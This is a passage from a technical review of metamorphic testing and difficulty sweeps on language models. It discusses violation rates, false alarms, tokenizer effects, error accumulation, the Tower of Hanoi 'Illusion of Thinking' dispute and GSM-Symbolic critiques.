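*Beyond Accuracy* introduced CheckList in 2020, a set of methods that combines invariance and directional tests with simple tests that have known answers. CheckList arranges these tests in a grid by the linguistic ability they test. According to Zheng and colleagues, it exposed basic failures in commercial language systems. The grid helps find regimes because it shows which abilities the failures are concentrated in. But a person has to think of the categories beforehand, and a model's regimes might not match them.

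METAL, a later system, applied 13 relations to three large language models on six tasks. It measured robustness, fairness and other qualities, but its developers did not check how many of the violations were false alarms. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni included that check in a much larger study.

### The test of GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2

Cho and colleagues reviewed 1,024 papers and found 44 that specified metamorphic relations for language tasks. These papers contained 191 distinct relations for 24 tasks. Most were invariance relations, and the next most common type only required the two outputs to differ.

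They implemented 36 of the relations and applied them to four tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, answering questions about a passage, rating the sentiment of a text, and naming the relationship between two people or things in a text. For each task, they drew 1,000 random inputs from a dataset with known answers. They used ordinary code for simple changes such as typos and extra spaces, and a language model, Hermes 2, for paraphrases and other complex changes. They ran 561,267 tests in total on three models that are now old: Hermes 2 itself, Meta's Llama 3.1 and a November 2023 version of GPT-4.

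The relations failed in 18% of tests on average. GPT-4 failed least often, at 14%, followed by Llama 3 at 18% and Hermes 2 at 21%. Failure rates varied far more between relations than between models. The models almost never violated the relation that if a first sentence implies a second and the second implies a third, the model should not judge that the first contradicts the third. Changing the capitalisation altered the answer in 10% of tests. Removing the keywords should change the answer but didn't in 39% of tests.

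The highest violation rate, 80%, was for a relation that swaps the two people or things. If a model describes Charles II as the son of Charles I, it should describe Charles I as the father of Charles II. But "predecessor" would also be correct, and an automatic comparison could count it as a violation. Cho and colleagues suspect that such cases explain much of the high rate.

They could also check whether the answer to each source input was correct, because the datasets came with labels. The table gives rounded figures for how often each combination occurred.

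| Task | Relation holds, source answer right | Relation holds, source answer wrong | Relation fails, source answer right | Relation fails, source answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging pairs of sentences | 59% | 23% | 13% | 6% |
| Answering questions about a passage | 67% | 21% | 9% | 3% |
| Rating sentiment | 59% | 13% | 22% | 5% |
| Naming relationships | 9% | 57% | 4% | 30% |
| All tests (approximate) | 53% | 27% | 11% | 10% |

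Source answers were wrong in about 37% of tests. In about 27% of tests, the source answer was wrong but the relation still held, so the relations flagged little more than a quarter of the wrong answers. In question answering, they flagged only about one in eight. Cho and colleagues explain that when the source answer is wrong, the follow-up answer is often wrong in a similar way, as in the absolute-difference program. One would expect this from a model that applies the same faulty procedure to both inputs.

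The 27% figure warrants some caution. The dataset for naming relationships lists several valid answers for each text, and Cho and colleagues kept one at random, so some of the "wrong" answers in that row were probably right. The percentages also count tests rather than questions, and each source input went through many relations, so a wrong answer that passed one may have failed another.

### Genuine faults and false alarms

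Cho and colleagues checked 967 violations by hand, about three for each combination of model, task and relation. They judged 62% to be genuine faults and the rest false alarms. These figures follow the paper's results section; its introduction gives 937 violations and labels the share of true positives with the abbreviation for "false positive". *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) also reports 62% true positives. The sample included as many violations from relations that rarely failed as from those that often did, so the share among all violations could differ. If it were also 62%, about 11% of all tests would have exposed a genuine fault.

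The most common cause of false alarms was a transformation that changed the input too much or too little. For example, one typo turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into a question about the "apitpul" of Chile. Others arose when the output comparison failed to recognise that "unknown" and a longer reply meant the same thing. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) describe their testing tool in *LLMORPH* and report false-alarm rates from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task.

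To see how much of this was due to chance, Cho and colleagues reran each of the 99,099 failed pairs nine times. Including the first run, 62% of the pairs failed at least six times out of ten, and 28% failed every time. They conclude that randomness is not a major concern. Randomness still matters to someone looking for a change of procedure, because the other 38% failed in half of the runs or fewer. They also didn't rerun the pairs that had passed, some of which might have failed on another run.

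Repeating a test doesn't remove false alarms either. Among the violations checked by hand, 21% of genuine faults recurred in all ten runs, compared with 46% of false alarms caused by a bad transformation. These false alarms tend to recur because the transformation has changed the follow-up question's meaning, and every run uses that same question. A tester who kept only the most persistent failures could therefore end up with a larger share of these false alarms.

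Even a genuine fault may be little help in working out what procedure a model used. In one example in *LLMORPH*, GPT-4o was asked which geological features glaciers form and had to answer using only a short text. The text stated that the area in which a glacier forms is called a cirque. The model answered "unknown", which is correct because the text doesn't name any features that glaciers form. After the tool added random spaces to the input, the model answered "cirque". Glaciers do carve out cirques, so the model may have changed procedure, relying on the text in the first run and on its general knowledge in the second. But the two outputs are also compatible with the model having relied on the text both times and misread it once.

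### Agents and newer models

Zheng and colleagues reviewed 93 studies available by April 2026. Of these, 70 apply metamorphic testing to language models or systems built on them and 34 use language models to help with the testing, so 11 do both. The number of studies has grown quickly since 2024. Most tests on language models still use single prompts or isolated outputs, and many studies run each test only once or a few times. Zheng and colleagues recommend repeating the tests and comparing whole distributions of outputs, much as Guderlei and Mayer did for conventional programs in 2007.

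Somewhat newer models than those in the Cho study also violate metamorphic relations. A tool called PromptOps tested models including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash by making small changes to yes-or-no questions, such as adding typos or substituting synonyms. In some settings, more than 30% of the answers changed. Such figures don't carry over to current models, which may fail less often or on different inputs.

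The survey also covers agents, which are systems in which a language model takes actions, such as operating a website. Two runs of an agent that books flights may produce different text but the same booking, so the benchmark ReliabilityBench compares the final state after each run. Another method, NoD-DGMT, looks for wasted effort by agents in a simulated environment. If a small change to the scene leads the agent to a plan that takes less effort, its original plan was not the best one. AgentAssay, from 2026, can return "inconclusive" as well as pass or fail, and condenses the record of each run into a short list of numbers.

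Records of this kind can show that an agent reached the same result by different steps in two runs, as with Gemini 2.5 Pro and its code tool. No relation between final results could detect that switch. However, the records cover only visible actions, so even when an agent takes the same steps twice, the model might have chosen them in different ways.

Zheng and colleagues call the work on dialogue systems and agents fragmented and insufficient. Terragni lists relations for agents as future work. One example is that calling several agents in a different order should not change the final answer under well-defined conditions. Terragni also advises companies to rerun a fixed set of metamorphic tests whenever a model or its instructions change, and to watch for a shift in the violation rate. A shift would show that something had changed, but if the rate stayed the same, the new model might still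 be failing on different inputs.

### Why these tests rarely reveal regimes

An overall violation rate is very useful for finding faults, but an average can hide a regime. *From Principles to Practice* (2026) tested four relations, on 5,000 pairs each, in a model that analyses satellite images of land. The overall violation rate was 24.1%, but the rates for individual relations ranged from 9.1% to 47.2%. The highest rate was for a relation that requires the output to move in only one direction as a measure of vegetation rises, and the model produced physically impossible results for parcels with a lot of vegetation. The model's ordinary accuracy score was good and did not reveal the problem.

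The paper then reduced the overall rate to 3.8%, partly by training on difficult examples and partly by adding a fixed rule that corrects the output to satisfy the vegetation relation. The rule helps users, but it makes the relation useless for studying the model, because the corrected output satisfies the relation whatever the model does.

Cho and colleagues report violation rates by relation, task and model, but not by properties of the input such as length. Question answering had the lowest violation rate, 12%, with texts averaging 137 words, while naming relationships had the highest, 32%, with texts averaging 182 words. These results don't show whether length matters, because the tasks differ in many other ways. Testing that would require varying only the length within a single task.

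Sweeps are rare in this literature. *GenFair* (Srinivasan and Abdel, 2025) comes close in testing whether language models treat people fairly. It uses boundary value analysis, a standard technique that tries inputs at the edges of a range. One example compares the replies to an 18-year-old and a 65-year-old who both ask for career guidance. The tone should not depend on age. GenFair detected faults at a rate of 0.73 for GPT-4, compared with 0.54 for a template-based method. But the testers chose 18 and 65 as the boundaries. If the model's replies changed abruptly at 40, the comparison might reveal a difference without showing where it began, and if they changed at 30 and changed back at 50, it might reveal nothing.

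Two projects in the survey by Zheng and colleagues compare more than two inputs at a time. Turbulence generates families of programming questions by varying the details of one template, and checks whether a model can solve every question in a family. Synedrion, which develops tax software, compares how quickly the tax rises across several taxpayers. This comparison is well suited to detecting regimes because a progressive tax has a different rate in each bracket. However, the law defines the brackets, so the tester knows where to look, whereas someone testing a language model would have to discover where the model's regimes change.

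The choice of relations also matters. For conventional programs, Xie and colleagues repeat the advice to prefer relations that make the second run differ most from the first, and later work on metamorphic coverage measures that difference directly. Cho and colleagues chose their 36 relations mainly because earlier studies had used them, because they suited one or several tasks, or because they were easy to understand. These reasons are sensible for a broad survey of faults, but they don't select for pairs likely to cross a border between procedures.

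DrHall, a system for detecting made-up facts, tries to make a model use different procedures to answer the same question. Zheng and colleagues describe prompting the model in several ways, for instance by requesting step-by-step reasoning or by using several languages. The premise is that a made-up answer will change when the procedure changes. But DrHall can't observe which procedure the model uses. If the answers agree, the model may have used one procedure throughout, or several that lead to the same answer.

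Zheng and colleagues warn that consistency tests miss a false belief that a model repeats however the question is worded. One remedy is to add edits that should change the answer. *Metamorphic Evidence as a Runtime Reliability Signal for Small Language Models* (2026) pairs an edit that preserves the meaning of a problem with one that reverses a comparison or changes a quantity. A model that repeats a memorised answer passes the first test but normally fails the second.

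False alarms can also become more common along a sweep and look like a change in the model, a problem that matters little when the aim is to count faults. Suppose a program adds random typos, and each word has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being damaged in a way that changes the correct answer. For a text of 20 words, the chance of at least one such error is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%. For 180 words, it is about 16%. The violation rate would rise with length even if the model handled every text in the same way. When a language model writes the follow-up inputs, as Hermes 2 did, the rate could even jump suddenly, because the model that paraphrases may itself work differently on long texts. The regime change would then be in the paraphrasing model, not the model being tested.

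The survey has a section on using metamorphic tests to uncover the internal mechanisms of models, but much of its evidence comes from outputs. MetaCompress compared small models with the larger ones they had been trained to imitate. The small models were about as accurate, but under adversarial attack their performance fell by up to 285% more. Zheng and colleagues take this to mean that the small models fail to reproduce the internal representations of the large ones, which is plausible, but differences in outputs can't establish it. A study by De Koning and colleagues on repairing faulty programs comes closer to uncovering a mechanism. They rewrote programs without changing what they do, and found that a model's performance dropped more when the code had been highly predictable to it. This suggests that the model had partly memorized the repairs. The evidence includes the probabilities a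 model assigns to a text as well as its answers, but it doesn't identify a separate mechanism for memorization.

Studies that set out to find faults should not be criticized for this. A random sample of realistic inputs is a good way to estimate how often users will encounter a failure, and a sample concentrated around a suspected border would give a worse estimate. Cho and colleagues have published their experimental data, so anyone could sort the tests for one task by input length and look for a jump in the violation rate. But a typo or a change of capitals barely alters the length of a text, so very few pairs made by these changes would have one input on each side of the jump.

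## Experiments that vary size and difficulty

Sweeps are rare in metamorphic testing, but researchers in other fields have run them on language models by varying the size of a number, puzzle or list step by step and looking for an abrupt change in the output. Several found one. Such a change could mean that the model switched procedures, but it could also come from errors accumulating in a single procedure or from a flaw in the test.

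### Looking for a peak

*Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues, 2024) adapts a method that physicists use to find abrupt changes in matter without choosing a property to measure beforehand. In the simplest experiment, the researchers gave a model the prompt "T is larger than 42. True or False?" with a different whole number in place of T each time.

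For each number, they had the model generate 10,280 short replies and used the probabilities that it assigned to them. They then examined every gap between neighbouring numbers. For the gap between 42 and 43, they averaged the distributions of replies for 40, 41 and 42, did the same for 43, 44 and 45, and calculated how much the two averages differed. If P(x) and Q(x) are the average probabilities of a reply x on the left and right of the gap, their preferred measure can be written as

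D = ½ Σₓ (P(x) − Q(x))² / (P(x) + Q(x))

D is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no output in common. A peak in D marks a possible transition. Suppose a model outputs "True" 10% of the time for numbers up to 42 and 90% of the time for larger ones, and otherwise outputs "False". D is then 0.64 at the gap between 42 and 43, 0.31 one step to either side, 0.10 two steps away, and 0 beyond that. The tester doesn't have to know the right answers or state how the outputs should be related.

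Two instruction-tuned models, one from Mistral and the other Nvidia's version of Meta's Llama 3, showed a clear peak around 42. Base models, which have not had the tuned models' extra training in following requests, gave a flat curve. Arnold and colleagues conclude that the tuned models, unlike the base models, seem able to put whole numbers in order. A flat curve might also mean that a base model ignored the question and continued the text.

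The correct answer changes at 42, so the peak there is not evidence of a new procedure. A program that subtracts 42 from every number and checks whether the result is positive would produce the same peak.

In another sweep, they varied the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words. The smallest model they tested had one peak near 0.02, where its replies went from almost fixed to more varied, and another near 0.5, where they began to turn into disordered text. They also found the second kind of transition in a basic model that picks words by their overall frequency, regardless of the surrounding words. That model has only one way of choosing words, so a peak can appear without a switch from one way to another.

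### A border in the input encoding

When the prompt was just a number, every model in the Pythia family of open research models had a peak between 2020 and 2021. Arnold and colleagues trace this peak to the tokenizer, the software that splits text into the tokens a language model processes. Pythia's tokenizer turns each number in a range below 2021 into one token and each number from 2021 upwards into two. The Llama and Mistral tokenizers split numbers by rules that don't depend on how common a number is, and those models had no peak there.

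This border is real and not visible in the output, but it arises before the neural network runs. The network may handle the two tokens of 2021 like any other pair of tokens, or it may have a separate way of dealing with split numbers. The peak is compatible with both, so it shows that the network's input changed but not whether its procedure changed too.

The same problem can affect any sweep over the size of numbers. If a tokenizer groups digits in threes, for example, 999 is one token and 1000 is two, so a break there could come from the grouping rather than the extra digit itself. Before running a sweep, a tester can mark where the number of tokens changes. Comparing models with different tokenizers also helps, as it did here.

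The Mistral models and the base version of Llama 3 had a smaller peak around 2023 and 2024. Arnold and colleagues suggest this is because the models' training data ended at about that time. If so, the same prompt revealed one border from the tokenizer and another from the training data.

Peaks can also come from a single odd point. When Arnold and colleagues compared versions of a model saved during training, some peaks appeared because one version behaved differently and the next returned almost to normal. They confirmed this by comparing the versions immediately before and after that version. A tester could do the same with numbers. If 1984 produces strange replies but 1983 and 1985 produce replies similar to each other, there is no border at 1984.

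### How a constant error rate can look like a collapse

Most other sweeps measure only accuracy, which can fall steeply without any change in the model's procedure. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of error at each step of a task, the errors are independent, and it never corrects them. Its chance of completing n steps without an error is 0.99ⁿ, which is 90% for 10 steps and 37% for 100.

The fall looks more sudden when the number of steps grows faster than the quantity being varied. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. A model with a 1% error rate per move would have these chances of success:

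| Disks | Moves | Chance of no error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 93% |
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% |

There is no border at about seven disks, although a tester who saw the model usually succeed with five and almost never with nine might infer one. If the error rate were 0.1% instead, the model would still succeed 36% of the time with ten disks, so the apparent border would move up by about three disks.

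Real models sometimes recover from their mistakes. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that models trained to reason at length recovered from errors two to three times as often as ordinary instruction-tuned models on tests that reward step-by-step computation, but that the ordinary models recovered more often on one logic test. If the model in the example corrected a quarter of its errors, its chance of success at 100 steps would be 47% instead of 37%. The decline would be slower, but explaining it would still not require a second procedure.

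### Relations for addition

Addition has many exact relations, and in *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models on three requirements, using numbers of up to 20 digits. Swapping the two numbers should not change the answer, replacing every digit with an arbitrary symbol should not affect accuracy, and accuracy should never rise as the numbers get longer. The models failed all three requirements, and Yan and colleagues conclude that the models match familiar patterns and have not learned the rules of addition.

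The researchers ran most sums ten times and counted a violation when a model got a sum right in one order and wrong in the other in at least five runs. At temperature 0, Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, had violations in 7,442 of 50,000 pairs, or 15%. But it got only 83% of sums right. If its errors in the two orders were independent, it would get A + B right and B + A wrong in 0.83 × 0.17 = 14% of pairs. For Llama 3.1 8B, which got 43% of sums right, the same calculation gives 25%, and the observed rate was 27%. In the paper's text, violations also include pairs that fail in the opposite direction. Under that definition, independent errors would have produced nearly twice as many violations as observed.

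On either count, the violations are unsurprising given the models' overall accuracy. A single unreliable procedure that makes errors on different digits when the order changes would produce them. Swapping is also a poor way to look for a boundary that depends on length, because swapping two equally long numbers leaves the lengths unchanged.

Replacing digits with symbols had a much larger effect. The accuracy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, fell from 99.8% to 7.5%, and that of DeepSeek-V3 fell from 99% to 16%. However, the follow-up task has more steps than the original. One way to solve it is to translate the symbols into digits, add them, and translate the answer back. For two ten-digit numbers, that means translating about 31 symbols. A model that translated each symbol correctly 92% of the time and then added perfectly would get 0.92³¹, or 7.5%, of the answers right. The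 drop therefore doesn't show that the model lacks a general procedure for adding.

Some other results fit this explanation. An ordinary Llama model with 70 billion parameters (adjustable weights) got the digit-by-digit addition right in 74% of ordinary sums and 1% of symbolic ones, as graded by another language model. A version trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 got 69% and 43% right. Writing out the intermediate steps may have reduced the translation errors. On the other hand, when Yan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on symbolic sums, its accuracy on them rose from 0.6% to 31%, while its accuracy on ordinary sums fell from 83% to 0%. If the model had a single procedure for both, one would expect training on one kind of sum to help with the other, although the retrained model might simply have started to answer everything in symbols.

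The results for length are harder to explain by accumulating errors. Yan and colleagues report that many models got worse at 4 to 6 digits, improved at 8 to 10 and then declined again. In their detailed figures for Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy plateaued instead of rebounding. It fell from 99% at three digits to 79% at nine, stayed at about 79% up to thirteen, and was down to 52% at nineteen. A constant error rate per digit that produced 79% accuracy at nine digits would have produced about 71% at thirteen.

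Yan and colleagues take the uneven decline as a sign that models use different shortcuts for different lengths, though they acknowledge that they have not identified the mechanisms. They may be right, but in models that group digits into tokens, a change in the grouping could also make accuracy rise and fall. *Semantic Deception* (De Leeuw et al., 2025), a study of addition amid increasingly distracting text, notes that earlier research has found evidence both that models look up sums and that they have learned to add.

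### The dispute over puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, Apple, 2025) is the best-known study that varies difficulty. It tested models on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles, making each harder by adding disks, checkers, blocks or people. The study compared reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, with ordinary versions of the same models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking mode. It analysed 25 attempts per model at each size.

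Shojaee and colleagues found three ranges of difficulty, which they call "regimes". On easy puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On puzzles of medium difficulty, the reasoning models did better. On hard puzzles, the accuracy of both fell to almost zero. Shojaee and colleagues define the regimes by which kind of model does better, and that can change with difficulty even if neither kind changes how it solves the puzzles.

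Accumulating errors would produce this kind of collapse. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solutions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet considered during its reasoning were nearly all wrong from eight disks upwards, roughly where the table above places the collapse for a 1% error rate per move. As puzzles got harder, the reasoning models at first wrote more, but near the point of collapse they began to write less, even though most were well below their length limits. Accumulating errors explain this less well, because a model that kept applying the same step-by-step procedure should have needed more text. The drop in length is therefore better evidence of a change in procedure than the fall in accuracy is.

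Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written mostly by the AI model Claude Opus, argued that the test was largely to blame. In a repetition of the Tower of Hanoi experiment, one model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Lawsen estimated that each move takes about 10 tokens to list, so a limit of 64,000 tokens would allow 12 or 13 disks. By Lawsen's own account, most models collapsed before nine disks, so the limit can't have cut them off. Lawsen's explanation is that the models chose to stop early.

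If so, some of the models did switch procedures, from listing every move to describing the pattern. The change is not hidden when a model's output states this. But the grading program marked the answer as a failure either way, and someone who saw only the accuracy would not know that the model had stopped listing moves on purpose.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and reports very high accuracy from a small number of trials. This suggests that the models knew the method, but it doesn't show that they could carry out all 32,767 moves themselves, because writing the program takes far fewer steps than following it.

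Lawsen's objection to the river-crossing puzzle is the strongest. In this puzzle, pairs of people must cross in a small boat without forming a forbidden group. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, no solution exists, so scores of zero at these sizes can't be used to judge the models. The boat's capacity also rose from two to three when the number of pairs rose from three to four, so the sweep changed more than one quantity.

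In the reply's version of the calculation, a model with a constant 99.99% accuracy per token would complete 10,000 tokens without an error only 37% of the time. Lawsen doubts that this limits real models, which can adapt. In *On Illusion of Thinking*, msukhareva objects that moves are not independent, since later moves become easier once a model has found the pattern, but agrees that the river-crossing test was flawed.

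### Repetitions on newer models

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) extended the experiment to nine puzzles and to models including GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, which newer releases have since overtaken. The models still collapsed, but at different points. On the fourth level of the Tower of Hanoi, only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 avoided complete collapse. GPT-5 Pro was the strongest on pure logic problems, succeeding up to the sixth level, while only DeepSeek V3.2 solved the sixth level of Rubik's Cube.

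Utsho and colleagues reason that a model's performance should decline gradually if it carries out a genuine algorithm and collapse abruptly if it relies on superficial patterns. They undermine this reasoning themselves by noting that if each move is correct with probability p, the chance of success is roughly p raised to the number of moves, which leads to a sharp collapse in the Tower of Hanoi. They also define the threshold as the point of steepest decline, which every falling curve has. In the table above, this definition would put a threshold between six and seven disks, although the procedure never changes.

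The levels are too coarse to locate a border precisely. The label "collapse" covers any answer that was incomplete or that the grading program couldn't read, so it mixes failures of reasoning with failures to finish or to use the right format.

*LEAD* (2026) is better suited to separating the explanations. The prompt gives the model the best strategy for the puzzle. In one condition, the model produces many moves in a single response. In another, it sees only the current position and produces one move at a time. If single moves were equally reliable in small and large puzzles and only the long runs failed, accumulating errors would be the likely cause. If single moves suddenly became less reliable at a certain size, a change in the model's procedure would be more plausible.

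### Testing the shape of the decline

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, calculated how accuracy should fall if one procedure simply becomes noisier as a task gets longer. When adding two numbers, a model needs only a digit from each number and a carry at any one step, but it also gives some weight to irrelevant tokens. Raju and Netrapalli assume that the resulting errors build up with the length of the task, c, and that the model outputs a wrong token once the total error crosses a threshold. Accuracy is then

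a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

Here r is a noise rate, q is roughly the number of plausible kinds of wrong token, and Γ and γ are the gamma function and the lower incomplete gamma function. When q is 2, the formula simplifies to a = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)). With r = 0.0001, accuracy is almost 100% at length 10, 98% at 50, 63% at 100 and 22% at 200. So a single procedure can seem perfect over a wide range of lengths and then fail quickly as length increases. Raju and Netrapalli found that the simpler formula that assumes each output token has the same, independent chance of error fitted their data poorly.

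They tested their formula on eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. In the clearest test of input length, the models had to repeat a list in reverse order, which requires no planning, and only the length of the list varied. Accuracy followed the predicted curve for all three models, except that the formula overestimated Flash's accuracy on short lists. The result gives no reason to suspect a switch. Because the input and output grew together, the test can't separate trouble reading long lists from trouble writing them.

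For the Tower of Hanoi, Raju and Netrapalli fixed the input at ten disks and varied how many moves they asked for. They gave the models an explicit rule for choosing each move and labelled the disks at random so that a memorized solution would not help. Accuracy collapsed much as it had in the experiments by Shojaee and colleagues, and followed the curve. Because the models didn't have to work out a strategy, a breakdown in planning can't explain the collapse.

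A good fit does not prove the mechanism, especially since a version of the formula in which errors build up more slowly fitted about equally well. Raju and Netrapalli also tested the idea directly by making the digits easier to tell apart. They had Flash rewrite numbers as polynomials before multiplying, so each digit carried a label for its position. Flash then did better than Pro with the ordinary prompt.

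Ordinary addition was the exception. Flash and DeepSeek R1 followed the curve, but the formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose accuracy varied erratically with length. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that Pro uses different algorithms for different lengths. To test this, they wrote a prompt that avoided the word "addition" and told the model to split each number into a list of digits and follow a fixed series of steps. Pro's accuracy then followed the curve.

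This is the best evidence for a hidden regime change in any of these sweeps, because it tests a prediction of the suspected switch. If changes of algorithm caused the erratic results, forcing the model to use one algorithm should remove them, and it did. But the new prompt also split the numbers into separate digits, which would remove any irregularity caused by how the tokenizer groups digits. A prompt that separated the digits but let the model choose the algorithm would help distinguish the two explanations.

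## Experiments that vary wording and surface details

Making a number or a puzzle larger usually makes the task harder, so a fall in accuracy is difficult to interpret. Rewording a problem need not make it harder, so researchers have used small rewrites to test one idea about hidden procedures, the recall hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a model recalls the answer when a problem looks familiar and works it out otherwise. It is plausible because popular test problems are on the web with their solutions, and models may have trained on them. If the hypothesis is correct, a well-known problem and a new rewrite of it would be a crossing pair.

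### Four ways to change a problem

Suppose a well-known test set contains this problem: "Maya buys 6 boxes of 12 pencils and gives her brother 15 pencils. How many pencils does she have left?" The answer is 6 × 12 − 15 = 57. A tester can change the problem in four ways without changing how it is solved.

| Change | New version | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Maya's 6 new boxes hold 12 pencils each. If she gives her brother 15 pencils, how many does she still have? | 57 |
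| New names | Tomas buys 6 boxes of 12 marbles and gives his cousin 15 marbles. How many marbles does he have left? | 57 |
| New numbers | Maya buys 36 boxes of 48 pencils and gives her brother 159 pencils. How many pencils does she have left? | 1,569 |
| Irrelevant sentence | The original problem, plus "Four of the pencils are shorter than the rest." | 57 |

The new numbers must satisfy the same formula as the old ones, and the other three changes should not change the answer. A paraphrase breaks the relation only if it prevents the model from recalling the answer and the model then miscalculates. New numbers are a stricter test because they make the remembered answer wrong.

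Paraphrasing is also easy to get wrong. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (Wahle, 2025) defines paraphrases as units of language that have the same meaning but can differ in words and structure. "We met at the club" and "We met at the nightclub" are paraphrases only if the club is a nightclub.

### GSM-Symbolic and its critics

In *GSM-Symbolic*, the best-known experiment of this kind, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024) turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school maths problems, into templates with blanks for names and numbers. They generated 50 new versions of each problem and tested 25 models, all of which are now old.

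Most models scored lower on the new versions. Google's Gemma 2 9B fell from 87% to 79.1% and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini from 88% to 82.1%, while GPT-4o barely changed, from 95% to 94.9%. Changing only the names had little effect on average accuracy, but changing the numbers lowered it more. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some of the original problems had leaked into the training data. They also hypothesised that the models copy reasoning steps from that data rather than reason logically.

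Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, objected that 100 problems are too few to measure the original score precisely. Gemma 2 9B's 87 correct answers are compatible with a true accuracy between about 79% and 92%, a range that barely includes its score on the new versions. Of the 25 models, they found that three did significantly worse on the new versions, one (Llama 3 8B) did significantly better, and 21 showed no significant difference. Two of the four significant results are doubtful because Mirzadeh and colleagues list identical scores on the new versions for Llama 3 8B and its instruction-tuned variant, and likewise for Gemma 7B, which suggests a copying error. When Ivanova and colleagues analysed groups of models together, they found weak evidence of a decline.

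They also noticed that the new numbers were often larger. In one template, the original total was 62 toys, but the new versions used totals between 100 and 500. From separate tests of addition, they estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three calculations right 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6% with numbers closer to the original. That 4.5-point gap is about three-quarters the size of the model's overall 5.9-point decline. For Llama 3 8B, the estimated gap was only 0.8 points.

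Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that models are reliable at arithmetic with numbers of this size. In Gemma 2 9B's written solutions, 98.9% of the calculations were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new versions. If a solution takes four independent calculations, this difference would lower the chance of getting them all right by about 2.3 percentage points, which leaves most of the model's 7.9-point decline unexplained.

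They accept that the declines are not significant under their critics' assumptions, but reject those assumptions. In their view, a model that truly understands a problem should solve the renamed version if and only if it solves the original. Testing this means checking an invariance relation for each pair of problems instead of comparing averages. Gemma 2 9B did not satisfy the relation, but a model that used a single procedure and made occasional errors would not satisfy it either.

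Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the experiment on 20 of the models, using a statistical method that allows for differences in difficulty between problems. Only eight models showed a significant change. They measured the size of the numbers in a problem by adding up the base-10 logarithms of all its whole numbers, which gives about 3.0 for the original pencil problem and 5.4 for the version with new numbers. After they accounted for this, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight models.

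Długosz and colleagues also asked the models to write a Python function and let a computer do the arithmetic. With this prompt, the decline in performance of Microsoft's Phi-2 was no longer significant, which suggests that it had struggled with calculation. Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral, a model trained for maths, are more likely to have relied on recall. Their performance declined only with the original prompt format, and larger numbers affected it little or not at all. The researchers could find no explanation for these two models' results except patterns learned from training data, but they acknowledge that extreme sensitivity to the format could produce the same results.

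### When an irrelevant sentence is relevant

Mirzadeh and colleagues reported much larger declines when they added a detail that should not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. On such problems, accuracy fell to 63.1% for GPT-4o and 77.4% for o1-preview, the best model in the study.

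Ivanova and colleagues found that this decline was significant for every model, so chance can't explain it. Neither can recall of old answers, because these problems also had new numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that models turn statements into operations without understanding them. Alternatively, the sentence may change the problem's meaning, since someone who mentions that five kiwis are small might well want to leave them out of the count.

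*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* tested this explanation in a March 2026 experiment. Apple had not released its irrelevant sentences, so the experiment used Claude Opus 4.6 to write new ones and GPT-5.5 to check them. GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of the 945 sentences to be irrelevant. It accepted one that mentioned days off in February when the question was about a later month. It rejected one that gave last month's sale price, because a reader might take that to be the current price.

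The decline was about as large as in the original study with all 945 sentences, but with the 117 that passed, it was between 0 and 2 percentage points for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and not statistically distinguishable from zero. The GPT-4o result is the most informative because the experiment used a version from 2024, so the decline disappeared because the sentences changed, not because the model had improved. A sample of 117 problems can't rule out a decline of two or three points, but it rules out one of thirty. Much of the original effect was therefore probably a false alarm of the kind Cho and colleagues often found when testing language models.

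### Simple and hard changes

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of American high-school competition problems. Twelve annotators with a strong background in mathematics wrote two new versions of each problem, changing as little text as possible. The original method of solution still works on the simple version but fails on the hard one. Both versions have a different answer from the original problem, so a model could not succeed by repeating the original answer.

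The study tested 18 models, which are also now old. o1-mini scored 94.3% on the originals, 95.0% on the simple changes and 78.5% on the hard changes. GPT-4o scored 67.0%, 62.0% and 39.4%, respectively.

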